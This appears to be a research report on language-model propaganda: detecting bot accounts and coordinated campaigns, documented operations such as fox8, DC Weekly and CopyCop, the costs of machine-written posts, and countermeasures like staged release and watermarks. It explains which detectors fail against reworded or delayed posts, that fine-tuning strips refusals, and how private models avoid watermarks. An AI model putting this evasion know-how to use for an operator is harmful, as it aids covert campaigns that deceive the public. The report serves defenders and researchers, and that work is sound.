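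The two detectors that were weakest on single posts gained least from judging accounts instead: Binoculars rose from 0.55 to 0.69 and Fast-DetectGPT from 0.54 to 0.67. But OSM-Det, which also scored poorly on single posts, rose from 0.62 to 0.86. Two of the researchers' own classifiers had almost the same AUC on single posts, 0.720 and 0.722, but reached 0.989 and 0.941 on accounts, presumably because the second one's errors were more concentrated in particular accounts. A test on single posts therefore can't show which detector will be better at judging accounts.

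Pooling an account's posts could make flags far more reliable. Suppose 1 per cent of accounts are bots and detector scores follow bell curves. With a pooled AUC of 0.989, a platform could set a threshold that wrongly flags one real account in 1,000 and still catches about 56 per cent of the bots. About 85 per cent of its flags would then be right. With single posts and an AUC of 0.72, a threshold with the same false-alarm rate would catch about 1 per cent of machine posts.

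A trial on ordinary Twitter accounts went much worse. Yang and Menczer averaged each account's scores from the detector that OpenAI later withdrew, and chose the threshold that best separated the known bots from a set of human accounts. When they applied it to 1,986 accounts picked from a random sample of tweets, it flagged 815 of them, or 41 per cent. They examined the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand, and only a few looked suspicious. The detector gave high scores to "amen" and "thank you", and many of the false alarms had just one or two very short tweets, so averaging couldn't help much.

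An account's average score can also hide the fact that a person and a model take turns running it. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) therefore adds the spread of the scores, the highest and lowest scores, and the share above a threshold, and combines these with behavioural data. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes looking for sudden changes in an account's writing style over time, which may mean that the owner has sold the account or handed it to a program.

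### The fox8 botnet

While checking their 100 accounts, Yang and Menczer noticed that some of the bot-like ones kept linking to the same three websites. The sites looked like news outlets but copied their articles from real publishers, and all three had been registered within two days in February 2023. The researchers searched for accounts that linked to any of the sites and found 1,140, which they named the fox8 botnet after one of the sites. The accounts mostly promoted cryptocurrency, not politics.

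Individually, the accounts looked ordinary. Most were more than seven years old, so a check for recently created accounts would have missed them. They had 74 followers on average and posted selfies stolen from other people. Botometer, a widely used tool that uses over 1,000 account features, flagged almost none of them as bots.

The bots were much more conspicuous as a group. Each followed about 13 others in the botnet, with little variation, whereas real follower counts are very uneven. Two bots were about twelve times as likely to have exchanged a reply as two other accounts that had posted the ChatGPT phrase. The bots also divided their activity similarly, averaging 26 per cent original tweets, 36 per cent replies and 38 per cent retweets or quotes, while the human accounts varied widely. Yang and Menczer suspect that one program decided what every bot did and how often.

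The search worked only because the operator carelessly let the bots post ChatGPT's refusals, which a filter for a few stock phrases would have caught. A fine-tuned GPT-2 wouldn't need the filter, since nobody trained it to refuse anything. The method therefore can't find the kind of operation that people feared in 2019, and Yang and Menczer called fox8 "likely the tip of the iceberg".

Researchers still use fox8 as a standard test, but its comparison accounts are a problem. Yang and Menczer took the human tweets from collections made years before ChatGPT, to be sure that people had written them. The bot and human tweets therefore differ in period and probably in subject as well as in authorship.

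### Links, timing and meaning

Most methods for finding coordinated accounts count how often two accounts do the same thing. Raw counts are misleading, because two busy news channels covering the same war will publish many similar posts. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, ran into this problem on Telegram and corrected for the number of posts:

strength of tie = matching pairs of posts ÷ √(posts by first channel × posts by second channel)

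Suppose two news channels publish 200 posts each and have 40 matching pairs. The strength of their tie is 40 ÷ 200 = 0.2. Two campaign channels with 50 posts each and 25 matching pairs score 25 ÷ 50 = 0.5, so their tie is stronger even though they have fewer matches.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis then tested how easily a campaign could avoid notice. They added campaigns of 5 to 20 invented channels to real data from up to 195 Telegram channels about the wars in Gaza and Iran. A language model wrote all the posts for the invented channels. Most were ordinary remarks about the day's news, but a few promoted a fictional claim, such as a rumour about a humanitarian corridor.

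| What the method compares | Campaign it catches | AUC | Campaign it misses | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Copied posts | 1.00 | Reworded posts | 0.36–0.53 |
| Posting times | Posts within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| Links | Posts with a shared link | 1.00 | Posts without a link | No useful signal |

Campaigns once had to pay staff to reword posts, but a language model can do it for almost nothing. Delaying a post by a few hours or leaving out a link has always been free, but a campaign meant to promote a website, as fox8 was, can't leave out the link.

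Comparing the meaning of posts worked better. A program turned each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so it could match paraphrases and translations between English and Russian. It found every campaign that posted its claim four times a day per channel, with an AUC of 1.00.

When the campaign's channels posted a vague claim only once a day, the AUC was still 0.87 to 0.94, but those scores overstate how useful the method was. At most one of the ten channels it ranked most suspicious belonged to the campaign. In the hardest case, catching 80 per cent of the campaign's channels required wrongly flagging 17 per cent of the real ones, or roughly 30 real channels for every eight fakes.

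Those mistakes fell unevenly across political groups. The method flagged 30 per cent of the "alternative geopolitics" channels, 27 per cent of those aligned with Iran, 2 per cent of the Palestinian and Arab ones and none of the Israeli ones. The exact rates mean little because some groups were tiny; there were only eight Israeli channels, for example. But channels that relay the same sources will look coordinated, and a moderator who relied on this method could silence one side of an argument more than the other.

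Detection could become harder still if ordinary users also write with AI. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulated Telegram in which a language model wrote for all the channels. Every method failed there, because the typical innocent channel was about 40 times as similar to the others as in the real data. Some innocent channels had also repeated the campaign's claim in their own words, and the method flagged many of them as part of the campaign. A real campaign that wins supporters would cause the same problem.

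### Personas that are too consistent

Olejnik suggests looking for accounts that never waver. His artificial personas kept much the same tone and opinions across 180 different discussions. The typical persona's ideology score varied between replies by only about 6 per cent of its average. Real people get tired, change the subject and sometimes concede a point, so an account that does none of these might be a machine.

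Olejnik didn't test this on real accounts, and he had no human figure to compare with his 6 per cent. A committed campaigner may be just as predictable. The signal also depends on how the operator makes the posts. A prompted model gets the same instructions each time, but the fine-tuned Republican model sometimes praised Anthony Fauci, so its posts would look too inconsistent to come from one person. Olejnik also suggests that investigators ask a suspected bot about its life story. This seems more promising for models without a memory, such as the one behind the invented nurse who forgets her children, but questioning an account is slow.

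The nearest test on real accounts examined habits instead of opinions. Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, wrote each account's history as a string of symbols, with T for a post, r for a retweet and p for a reply. A second string recorded whether posts contained features such as links, hashtags and pictures. They cut the strings into segments and measured how much each segment differed from earlier ones. People usually changed their behavior a little. Some bots hardly changed, while others changed drastically, perhaps because someone had repurposed them.

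Automated accounts aren't always more uniform than people's. The fox8 bots' mix of posting, replying and retweeting changed about as much as people's did, and the kinds of content they posted changed more. This fits Olejnik's idea badly but doesn't refute it, because an account can switch between links and pictures while repeating the same opinion.

Ariyarathne and colleagues also used these changes to find members of 32 real influence operations. Their method had an average F1 score of 0.88, compared with 0.76 for synchronised activity, 0.56 for shared hashtags and 0.53 for shared retweets. F1 combines the share of fake accounts caught with the share of flagged accounts that are fake, and a perfect score is 1. However, they judged each account with a program trained on the other accounts in the same operation. The result therefore shows that an investigator who has already identified much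 of an operation can find more of it, but not that the method would discover a new one.

On fox8, two of the three older methods did better than behaviour change, which had an F1 score of 0.94. Shared retweets and synchronised activity both scored 0.99, while shared hashtags scored only 0.34. The age of the human tweets may partly explain the two high scores, since people tweeting years before the bots could hardly have been active at the same times.

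### Recognising a known operation

The security company FireEye fine-tuned GPT-2 to imitate the Internet Research Agency's posts, and also to recognise them. Rahman and colleagues added a layer that outputs how likely a post is to come from the operation, and trained the model on posts labelled "operation" or "benign". They also kept training it to predict the next word, which helped it learn faster and do better on new posts. They reported a high AUC on about 66,000 test posts and concluded that the classifier should work well on new material.

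This classifier detects resemblance to a known campaign, regardless of whether a machine wrote the posts. In principle, it could catch both the agency's employees and a model that imitates them. FireEye had built such a model, but Rahman and colleagues didn't report the results when they ran the classifier on its posts.

The main weakness of FireEye's test is its benign posts. They came from verified accounts, which at the time mostly belonged to public figures and prominent organisations. Almost any program could tell one of these posts, which announced an appearance on financial television, from an angry tweet about immigration, so the classifier may have learned to separate public relations from anger. Suppose it wrongly flagged 2 per cent of posts by verified accounts and 30 per cent of posts by ordinary partisans. The test would have measured only the 2 per cent error rate, even though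 the agency was imitating the partisans.

Ariyarathne and colleagues made a fairer comparison for their 32 operations by using control accounts that had discussed similar topics in the same periods. The test period also matters. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) recommends training detectors on past elections and testing them on current discussion, because fake personas change and old detectors often fail on new personas.

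### Researchers' access to platform data

Anyone can copy the text of a suspicious post, but finding a network requires follower lists, exact posting times and thousands of other accounts for comparison. Platforms have all of this, as well as data that outsiders never see, such as the IP addresses people log in from. Outside researchers used to get much of the public data through an API, which lets programs request data in bulk. Twitter, now X, withdrew free API access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a popular tool for studying public posts, in 2024, as Boutopoulou (2026) recounts in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*.

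Yang and Menczer found fox8 through Twitter's API and warned that it might become impossible to repeat the study or find new botnets. Later work suggests they were right to worry. Trokhymovych and colleagues (2026) used Reddit data ending in October 2018, exported Telegram chats by hand, and tested their detector on the bots from 2023. Ariyarathne and colleagues also relied on old Twitter data. Antonakaki and Ioannidis could collect over a million messages from 2025 only because Telegram still lets researchers download public channels through its API. Researchers are now drawn to the platforms that are easiest to study, which may not be where most influence operations are.

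The European Union is trying to reopen researchers' access to platform data through its Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to share data with them. Reddit was added to the list of such platforms in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025. According to *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026), €40 million of that was for failures such as defining eligible researchers too narrowly and handling their applications badly.

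In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan to fix this. As EUbusiness reported in *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), X promised to screen applications faster, provide public data free of charge, and stop using its terms to forbid eligible researchers from scraping (automatically collecting data from web pages). X has until January 2027 to make the changes and must then submit an audit. The Board for Digital Services, which advises the Commission, considered the plan insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in the audit.

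Platforms' internal data could be even more useful for finding networks. In July 2025, the European Commission adopted rules that let approved researchers request this data (*Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act*, 2025). Progress has been slow. In May 2026, officials were still meeting the platforms to help launch the first requests (*Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026).

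The law covers only research on risks in the European Union. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) reports that X gives researchers free access only in the cases the Act specifies and charges everyone else. TikTok requires an application, while Bluesky is open to all. Someone studying fake accounts in an American state election may therefore have to pay X for the data or study a different platform.

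## What influence operations have used, and what it saves them

The uplift from a language model is what an operator gains over the method it would otherwise have used. Suppose an operator needs 1,000 posts and can get them from a model for $150, including the wages of someone who checks them. If it would otherwise have paid writers $400, the uplift is $250. If it would have pasted one message into 1,000 accounts, the model costs more, but the posts are harder to match with one another. If it already uses a commercial chatbot, a private fine-tuned model mainly saves it from replacing accounts that the chatbot's provider closes. A model may also let the operator do something it couldn't do before, such as write passable Swahili.

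### Whether anyone used GPT-2

Nobody has publicly documented an influence operation that used a fine-tuned GPT-2. OpenAI found no direct misuse while it was releasing the model in 2019. Raterink (2021), in *Assessing the risks of language model “deepfakes” to democracy*, reported that synthetic text had no impact on the 2020 US election. Perhaps the only notable synthetic media in that election was a generated profile photo for an invented person, used in a disinformation campaign against Hunter Biden.

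The lack of a known case is weaker evidence that no operation has used these models than it would be for a hosted model. An operator who runs GPT-2 on its own computer leaves no record with a provider, and ready-made detectors do little better than chance on short posts from fine-tuned models.

The absence of known cases is stronger evidence the more likely investigators were to catch such an operation. Suppose the chance that at least one operation had used GPT-2 was first put at 50 per cent. If investigators would have caught it one time in five, finding nothing lowers the estimate only to 44 per cent. If they would have caught it nine times in ten, the estimate falls to 9 per cent. A lone operator with a few dozen accounts is probably closer to the first case, while a large organisation is closer to the second because its staff talk to reporters, its documents leak and police seize its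 servers. So it is fairly unlikely that a big state agency relied on GPT-2 for years, but small-scale use could easily have gone unnoticed. By 2023 there was also little reason to choose GPT-2, since much better models were free to download.

### A Russian-backed news site before and after AI

The clearest evidence that a language model helped a real influence operation comes from DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues examined 22,889 articles the site published between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, it copied stories word for word from outlets such as the Russian state broadcaster RT, changing little except the name of the source. From that day it used OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite stories, largely from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the switch because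 the operators mistakenly published some of the model's notes, including a mention of GPT-3 and an explanation that the article favoured Republicans and Donald Trump.

After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had during the busier part of the preceding months. The researchers left out late summer, when the site had slowed down, because including those weeks would have exaggerated the increase.

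The increase more likely came from using the model for other steps than from faster writing, because the site's staff had previously copied their articles, which takes very little time. Some of the stray notes included a score for a story's importance, such as 75 for one about alleged abuses by the US tax authority, so the operators were apparently using the model to choose stories as well as rewrite them. They may also have hired people or changed their software at the same time, and Wack and colleagues say they can't rule out other internal changes.

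The gain in originality is easier to attribute to the model. Anyone could find the source of a copied article by searching for one of its sentences, but the same search found nothing for the rewritten articles. The site had also depended on outlets that already had the slant it wanted. With a model to add the slant, it could start from mainstream stories and use Russian ones without paying a translator.

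Wack and colleagues also report that the articles covered a wider range of subjects, but their main measure doesn't quite show this. They calculated how evenly each article was spread across 28 topics, and the average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. That average measures how much a typical article mixes topics, so a site with 28 articles, each on a different topic, would score zero. The wider choice of sources is better evidence of breadth.

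The survey experiment found DC Weekly's newer articles, produced with GPT-3, no less persuasive than its older ones, using ten from each period. The older articles came from other outlets, so GPT-3 roughly matched professional partisan writing, a higher standard than anything the site's own staff had produced.

DC Weekly's most successful story was the false claim that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, and so did members of the US Congress. It was one of more than a dozen stories that the operators had carefully invented. The thousands of rewritten articles probably served mainly to make the site look like a working newspaper to anyone who followed a link to the yacht story.

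### From OpenAI's servers to a private Llama

The BBC exposed DC Weekly in December 2023, and similar sites named after other American cities appeared within months. The security company Recorded Future calls the wider network CopyCop. According to the company's report *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow, very likely runs the sites with support from Russian military intelligence. The network set up about 300 websites in the first nine months of 2025 and added its first pages in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili.

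CopyCop also appears to have stopped relying on Western AI companies. Recorded Future found a login page for private language models on a server linked to Dougan, and a French television interview with him showed a script for running such models. Recorded Future concluded that the network was probably using a version of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 that other people had altered to remove its refusals. There is good evidence that CopyCop runs its own models, but weaker evidence that it uses this one. The identification rests partly on a published article in which the generated text included a knowledge cutoff of January 2023, and the cutoff dates that models generate for themselves are often wrong.

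This state-backed operation, which runs a small open-weight model where the model's developer can't see it, is the closest documented case to what people feared from GPT-2. It lacks one element, fine-tuning on propaganda. Dougan told a meeting in Moscow in January 2025 that he had asked the Russian state news agency TASS for articles to train models on. Recorded Future doesn't report that he received them or trained anything.

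Some of the private model's articles were also published with its notes left in. One opened with a statement that the model couldn't visit external websites, and an "exclusive" about Russian military plans ended with a note about the clarity of the rewrite. Recorded Future suggests that removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions, which may be part of the cause. But DC Weekly had published the same kind of notes when it used GPT-3, so careless editing is at least as good an explanation.

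Olejnik wrote in August 2025 that no confirmed state actor had been observed running a significant operation on a hosted model. He thought covert operators would avoid a service whose owner could watch them, cut them off or expose their aims. On any ordinary reading, DC Weekly contradicts his claim. It was a Russian-backed site that published thousands of articles using a model that ran on OpenAI's servers. Williams and colleagues cite other possible counterexamples, including a disinformation campaign that used OpenAI's models against pro-Ukraine Americans and OpenAI's own account of disrupting covert influence operations. Olejnik's claim holds only if "significant" means that the machine-written text itself attracted the audience, which DC Weekly's text probably didn't do.

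Olejnik's reasoning is stronger than his claim, because this operation did move to private models. But Dougan publicly complained that Western models were biased against Russia's point of view, which is a different motive from fear of discovery. The known cases are also a skewed sample. A company such as OpenAI can report only operations on its own servers, so its threat reports make hosted models look more common among propagandists than they are.

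### A bot farm and a set of leaked documents

On 9 July 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had seized two domains and searched 968 accounts on X that belonged to a Russian bot farm. A deputy editor-in-chief at RT had organised development of the bot farm's software. An officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, later set up a private organisation with the Kremlin's approval and money, and its members used the software. The accounts posed as people, including a resident of Minneapolis.

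Officials called the bot farm "AI-enhanced", but its use of language models is poorly documented. The FBI's *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024), a joint advisory with Canadian and Dutch agencies, describes software that created fake personas in bulk, with generated profile photos and matching biographies. The software could also choose the topic and framing of a message to suit each persona. Neither the advisory nor the announcement identifies a language model. All four example posts in the announcement were videos, three of Vladimir Putin and one about foreign fighters in Ukraine, and posts like these need almost no writing.

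The advisory describes one group of accounts as the most legitimate-looking. The operators built these from collected data, without AI, and the accounts gained followers by being very active. Neither document reports how many people saw the bot farm's posts. X suspended many of the accounts before the government acted.

The Chinese company GoLaxy is a more ambitious case with less direct evidence. Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived; Vanderbilt experts call for action* (2025) describes nearly 400 pages of documents that professors Brett Benson and Brett Goldstein interpret as evidence of AI-driven campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. Their essay, quoted in Schneier's *Details About Chinese Surveillance and Propaganda Companies*, describes personas that adapt to each reader in conversation. It also reports that GoLaxy has profiles of at least 117 members of Congress and over 2,000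 other American public figures, though the company's active campaigns seem to have stayed in the Indo-Pacific. According to SC Media's *Chinese firm linked to AI propaganda campaign*, Goldstein said that GoLaxy uses systems like DeepSeek, a Chinese family of open-weight models.

Benson argued that cost, scale and human labour no longer limit propaganda as they once did. The documents may support that claim as a description of what GoLaxy wanted to sell or build, but Vanderbilt's announcement gives no figures for posts published, money saved or readers reached. A company that sells influence also has a strong incentive to make its product sound effective.

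GoLaxy denies that it is affiliated with any government agency or gives technical support to Beijing's activities in Hong Kong or Taiwan, according to The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025). Its claim of independence is hard to accept fully, because a research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded the company in 2010. But Defense One (2025) notes that nobody has publicly confirmed direct government control.

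Later work on the same documents has added more about targeting than about text. Taipei Times (2026) reported that the Taiwanese research group Doublethink Lab found a database recording Taiwanese politicians' party ties, careers, homes and religion. The project's stated purposes included monitoring opinion during elections and designing campaigns to divide Taiwanese society. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* places GoLaxy in a large Chinese industry that began by monitoring public opinion at home. The database of politicians could be as useful to hired writers as to a language model, so it isn't evidence of uplift from machine-written posts.

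### What a post costs

None of these operations has published its accounts, so estimates of savings come from models of the costs. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, compared a person who writes every post with a person who reads a language model's drafts and approves the usable ones:

cost of a human-written post = w ÷ L

cost of a machine-written post = (w ÷ (a × L) + c) ÷ p

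Here w is the hourly wage and L is the number of posts a person can write in an hour. The letter a stands for how many times faster a person can get and check a draft than write a post, c is the cost of running the model for one draft, and p is the share of drafts that are usable. Dividing by p accounts for the drafts the checker throws away.

Suppose a writer earns $6 an hour and writes 15 posts in that time, so each post costs 40 cents. If checking is six times as fast as writing, the same person can check 90 drafts an hour, at 6.7 cents each. Running the model adds 1 cent per draft, for a total of 7.7 cents.

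| Usable drafts | Cost per usable post | Compared with 40 cents |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 77 cents | 92% more |
| 25% | 31 cents | 23% less |
| 50% | 15 cents | 62% less |
| 75% | 10 cents | 74% less |
| 100% | 7.7 cents | 81% less |

Using the model breaks even here once about 19 per cent of its drafts are usable. Max Weiss kept 48 per cent of the GPT-2 comments he read, so even the smallest GPT-2 might have saved money. However, his comments were longer than most posts and would have taken longer to check.

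Musser repeated the calculation 10,000 times with different values, because the real ones are uncertain. Wages ranged from $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output from 5 to 25 posts an hour, based on reports about the Internet Research Agency and an apparently related Russian outfit. The average human-written post cost 44 cents, more than the 20 to 30 cents implied by Ludmila Savchuk's quota, partly because Musser included staff who wrote only five or six tweets an hour. On average, a model saved money once 25 per cent of its drafts were usable (plausible range 12 to 51 per cent).

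That range is wide mainly because nobody has measured how fast propagandists can check drafts. Musser estimated that checking is two to ten times as fast as writing, based on studies of programmers using AI to complete code. Checking whether a tweet expresses the right opinion may be much faster than checking code, in which case the model would save more.

Musser estimated that a language model would save an average of $3 million on a campaign of 10 million tweets if 75 per cent of its drafts were usable, with a plausible range of $430,000 to $9.4 million. Few campaigns are that large, but he estimated from the sizes of data files Twitter released that operations linked to Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey had each posted more than 10 million tweets by the end of 2021. Some of the largest campaigns were already heavily automated, however. Many of the Saudi and Egyptian posts were automatic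 quotations from the Quran, which a language model could hardly have made cheaper.

The bottom row of the table also shows that better models can save little more. When every draft is usable, 6.7 of the 7.7 cents go to the person who checks it. An operator can save most of that only by publishing without checking, which Musser thought would suit campaigns that aim to distract people and don't need good posts. CopyCop's stray notes suggest that other campaigns would publish obvious mistakes if they skipped the check.

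### Savings over a commercial chatbot

An operator who already uses a hosted model gains much less by switching to a private one. The main saving is that no provider can close the operator's accounts. Suppose a provider catches the operator once in every 1,000 drafts, and a worker paid $6 an hour takes an hour to set up a new account. Replacing accounts then adds 0.6 cents to the cost of each draft, or 0.7 cents to each usable post if 85 per cent of drafts are usable.

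Musser assumed that fine-tuning an open-weight model to the same standard would cost $600. The operator in this example would need about 85,000 posts to recover that, while Musser's own average break-even point was roughly 130,000. Fine-tuning has since become so cheap that preparing the data is most of the cost. If the whole job takes $60 of labour, the operator breaks even after about 8,500 posts, which a small campaign could manage. Training a new model from scratch, which Musser assumed would cost $4.6 million, would pay off only after about 410 million posts, so even a government would usually do better to adapt a free model, as CopyCop appears to have done.

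Operators don't always choose the cheapest method. Musser notes that faked videos remained a minor part of Russian operations long after the technology existed, and suggests that ease of use may matter more to propagandists than capability. Government departments that get bigger budgets for having more staff may not want to save labour at all, while private contractors have more reason to. In Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), C. Shawn Eib, who leads investigations at the detection company Alethea, said that generative AI had lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to sell these services. The technology may therefore help newcomers most, since they don't already employ a large staff of writers.

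### Accounts and audiences

Musser's model covers only the cost of writing, and he warns that maintaining a large set of fake accounts often costs more. Suppose a campaign spends $20,000 of its $100,000 budget on writing and the rest on accounts, websites and promotion. Cutting the cost of writing by 62 per cent would save $12,400, or about 12 per cent of the budget, and even eliminating it would save only 20 per cent.

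The operator could instead keep spending $20,000 on text and get about 130,000 posts rather than 50,000. But the same accounts would publish them to the same followers, who would have no more time to read than before. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) builds the same limit into a simulation of influence campaigns with up to 100,000 artificial users.

The known operations are consistent with this. The builders of the Russian bot farm began buying infrastructure in April 2022, and the posts the Justice Department quotes date from October and November 2023. Most of CopyCop's websites have hardly any visible audience. The network registered 120 of them in three days in May 2024, mostly to cover the US elections. In early June, Recorded Future (2024) found that their new AI-generated articles had received little or no amplification on social media. Of 35 American sites that Recorded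 Future found in 2025, only six had carried the network's original stories or received a mention on social media. The other 29 just republished rewritten news.

CopyCop reaches large audiences with faked videos, forged documents and interviews with invented whistleblowers, rather than with its synthetic articles. Pro-Russian influencers share this material with their existing followers. Recorded Future reports that these stories regularly reach the third level (spreading through communities on several platforms) and fourth level (getting into mainstream media) of a six-level scale for influence operations. The synthetic text helps by giving each story a plausible website to appear on, though a few hundred copied articles might do nearly as well until somebody searched for a sentence and found the original.

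Raterink had made a similar argument about the 2020 election. Verified politicians and media figures spread most of the misleading stories that year, so a propagandist might do better to spend money on "talking heads than on talking bots". The argument is weaker now that text costs much less to produce, but an influencer still brings an audience, which a language model can't provide.

Elections also produce a lot of AI material that isn't covert, which is easy to confuse with astroturfing when judging a campaign such as the 2026 US midterms. A candidate who pays for an AI-generated advertisement is promoting a message openly, even if the message is misleading. Spending on such advertisements therefore can't be used to estimate how many fake citizens were posting. To identify those, investigators would have to link particular accounts to a hidden operator, as they did with the 968 accounts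 on X, and then establish that a model had written the posts, which remained unclear even in that case.

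## What can be done, from model release to law

A propagandist who wants to use a language model needs an existing model, access to it, a way to spread the text, and readers whom the text affects. In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) sort possible countermeasures by which of these needs they would block. They drew on a workshop with 30 experts and surveyed many ideas without endorsing any. They thought that no single measure would remove the threat, that some would be socially infeasible or carry unacceptable risks, and that all needed much more research.

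Many of the proposed measures look effective against someone who rents a chatbot from a large company. It is much harder to stop someone who has downloaded a small open-weight model, fine-tuned it on partisan posts, and runs it at home behind fifty invented names, because no company sees the requests and nobody can recall the file. Measures that fail against this operator can still be worth having, since many propagandists are careless, but they don't address the worry that GPT-2 raised.

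Measures that target how models are built do badly on this test. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that developers could make models stick more closely to facts, or spread "radioactive data", which leaves a detectable trace in any model trained on it. Governments could restrict the collection of training data or control access to AI hardware. None of these measures changes a model that already exists. Hardware controls might slow down someone training a large model from scratch, but Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model for 30 cents on one rented graphics card. A more factual model would also suit an operator who posts true statements under the names of invented nurses.

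### OpenAI's staged release

OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 is the best-documented attempt to limit access to a model whose weights the developer meant to publish.

| Month in 2019 | What OpenAI released |
|---|---|
| February | The model with 124 million parameters |
| May | 355 million, plus sample texts from all four sizes |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

Solaiman and colleagues explain that the delays gave OpenAI time to weigh risks and benefits and to learn from each model before releasing a larger one. They also hoped the public would become slightly more sceptical readers in that time.

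Meanwhile, OpenAI gave four outside organisations early access under non-commercial agreements. Cornell University studied how readers reacted to the text, and the Middlebury Institute's CTEC studied extremist uses. The University of Oregon developed tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether fine-tuned output was still detectable. The agreements took extensive negotiation. Everyone else had to work with the smaller models and the published samples.

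OpenAI found minimal evidence of misuse, but this doesn't show that the delay prevented any. Solaiman and colleagues think people on public forums were discussing misuse because of the media attention that followed the announcement, so the warning may have created some of the interest in misuse. They also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

Outsiders could copy GPT-2 anyway. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, replicated it and planned to publish his version, then changed his mind after talking to researchers. A group at Brown University did publish a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. OpenAI accepted that it could not rely on secrecy, because it had already described the model and released the smaller versions.

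The smallest version could also do some damage. Max Weiss used it to write the comments he sent to the government about Idaho's Medicaid plan in October 2019, before OpenAI had released the largest version. Kreps and colleagues found that readers rated stories from the two largest models about equally credible, so most of the largest model's credibility was already available in August, when OpenAI released the second-largest.

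Many academics thought from the start that the model was nothing special, in which case the delay was unnecessary. But if OpenAI was right to worry, nine months was a short time to hold back a model that nobody can withdraw once it is released. Staged release is easier to defend for its effect on other developers. Grover, the news-writing model, also came out in steps, Hugging Face held back some of its internal models, and the software company Salesforce published an analysis of social effects alongside its model CTRL. Testing models before releasing them is a useful habit because release is irreversible, even if GPT-2 didn't need such caution.

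### Hosted models and the case for open weights

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can look for suspicious requests and close accounts. This probably deters newcomers and catches careless operators. A more determined operator can switch to its own models, as CopyCop, a Russian-backed network of fake news sites, appears to have done after using OpenAI's. Companies also train models to refuse some requests, but once the weights are public, anyone who has them can undo the refusals by training the model further.

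A government could go further and stop developers from publishing weights, but that would hurt defenders too. The detection method Binoculars runs on two freely available models. Dawkins and colleagues could show how badly commercial detectors handle fine-tuned text partly because they could fine-tune Llama themselves. Research that relies on hosted models is also harder to repeat. Olejnik points out that OpenAI withdrew several GPT-3-era models in January 2024 and a preview of GPT-4.5 in July 2025, so nobody can rerun experiments that used them. People also had ordinary uses for GPT-2 from the beginning, such as correcting grammar and completing code.

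Developers could instead give access only to researchers they trust, as OpenAI did with its four partners. That would preserve some of the research but also let companies choose who examines them.

The risk of propaganda alone seems a weak reason to withhold the next small model. Capable small models are already on people's computers, Olejnik found little difference between the four he tested, and better text helps an operator little once most drafts are usable. Olejnik concludes that defenders should focus less on access to models and more on finding and disrupting campaigns and the infrastructure that coordinates them.

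### How a watermark works

A watermark is a pattern that a developer's software hides in a model's choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the method the company is adding to its Claude models, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. When several next words would work equally well, a model normally uses a random number to pick one. With a watermark, the choice depends on a secret key and the few preceding words. The choice still looks random, but anyone with the key can check whether a text's words fit the pattern.

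In a simplified version, the key gives every candidate word a score of 0 or 1. The model draws two candidates according to its usual probabilities and writes the one with the higher score, or either one if they tie. Suppose "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely. Half the time the model draws the same word twice, and that word has a 50 per cent chance of scoring 1. The other half of the time it draws both words, and there is a 75 per cent chance that at least one scores 1. Overall, 62.5 per cent of the chosen words score 1, compared with 50 per cent in ordinary text. Neither word becomes more common in the long run, because the scores change with the preceding words.

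| Words chosen this way | 1s expected in ordinary text | 1s expected in watermarked text | Chance that ordinary text scores as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15 | about 19 | about 1 in 10 |
| 200 | 100 | 125 | about 1 in 4,000 |
| 400 | 200 | 250 | about 1 in 3 million |

A watermark on a single tweet would therefore be nearly useless in this version. Real systems use several rounds of scoring and need less text, but Anthropic warns that detection works poorly on small samples. Some words carry no signal because the key can't affect the choice. For example, only "Mathematica" fits after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia".

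A platform could get around the length problem by pooling an account's posts, since twenty posts of 30 tokens contain 600 tokens. But this works only if the posts come from a watermarked model and the platform can check for that watermark. Each developer has its own key, so a test for Claude's watermark can't detect text from another company's model.

An operator with a private copy of the model controls how it picks words, and can avoid the watermark by using an ordinary random number generator. Developers could instead try to train the watermark into the weights, so that it appears whatever software runs the model. Gu, Li and colleagues found in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2024) that models can learn to produce a watermark but lose it after fine-tuning on normal text. An operator who fine-tunes a model on partisan posts might therefore remove the watermark unintentionally.

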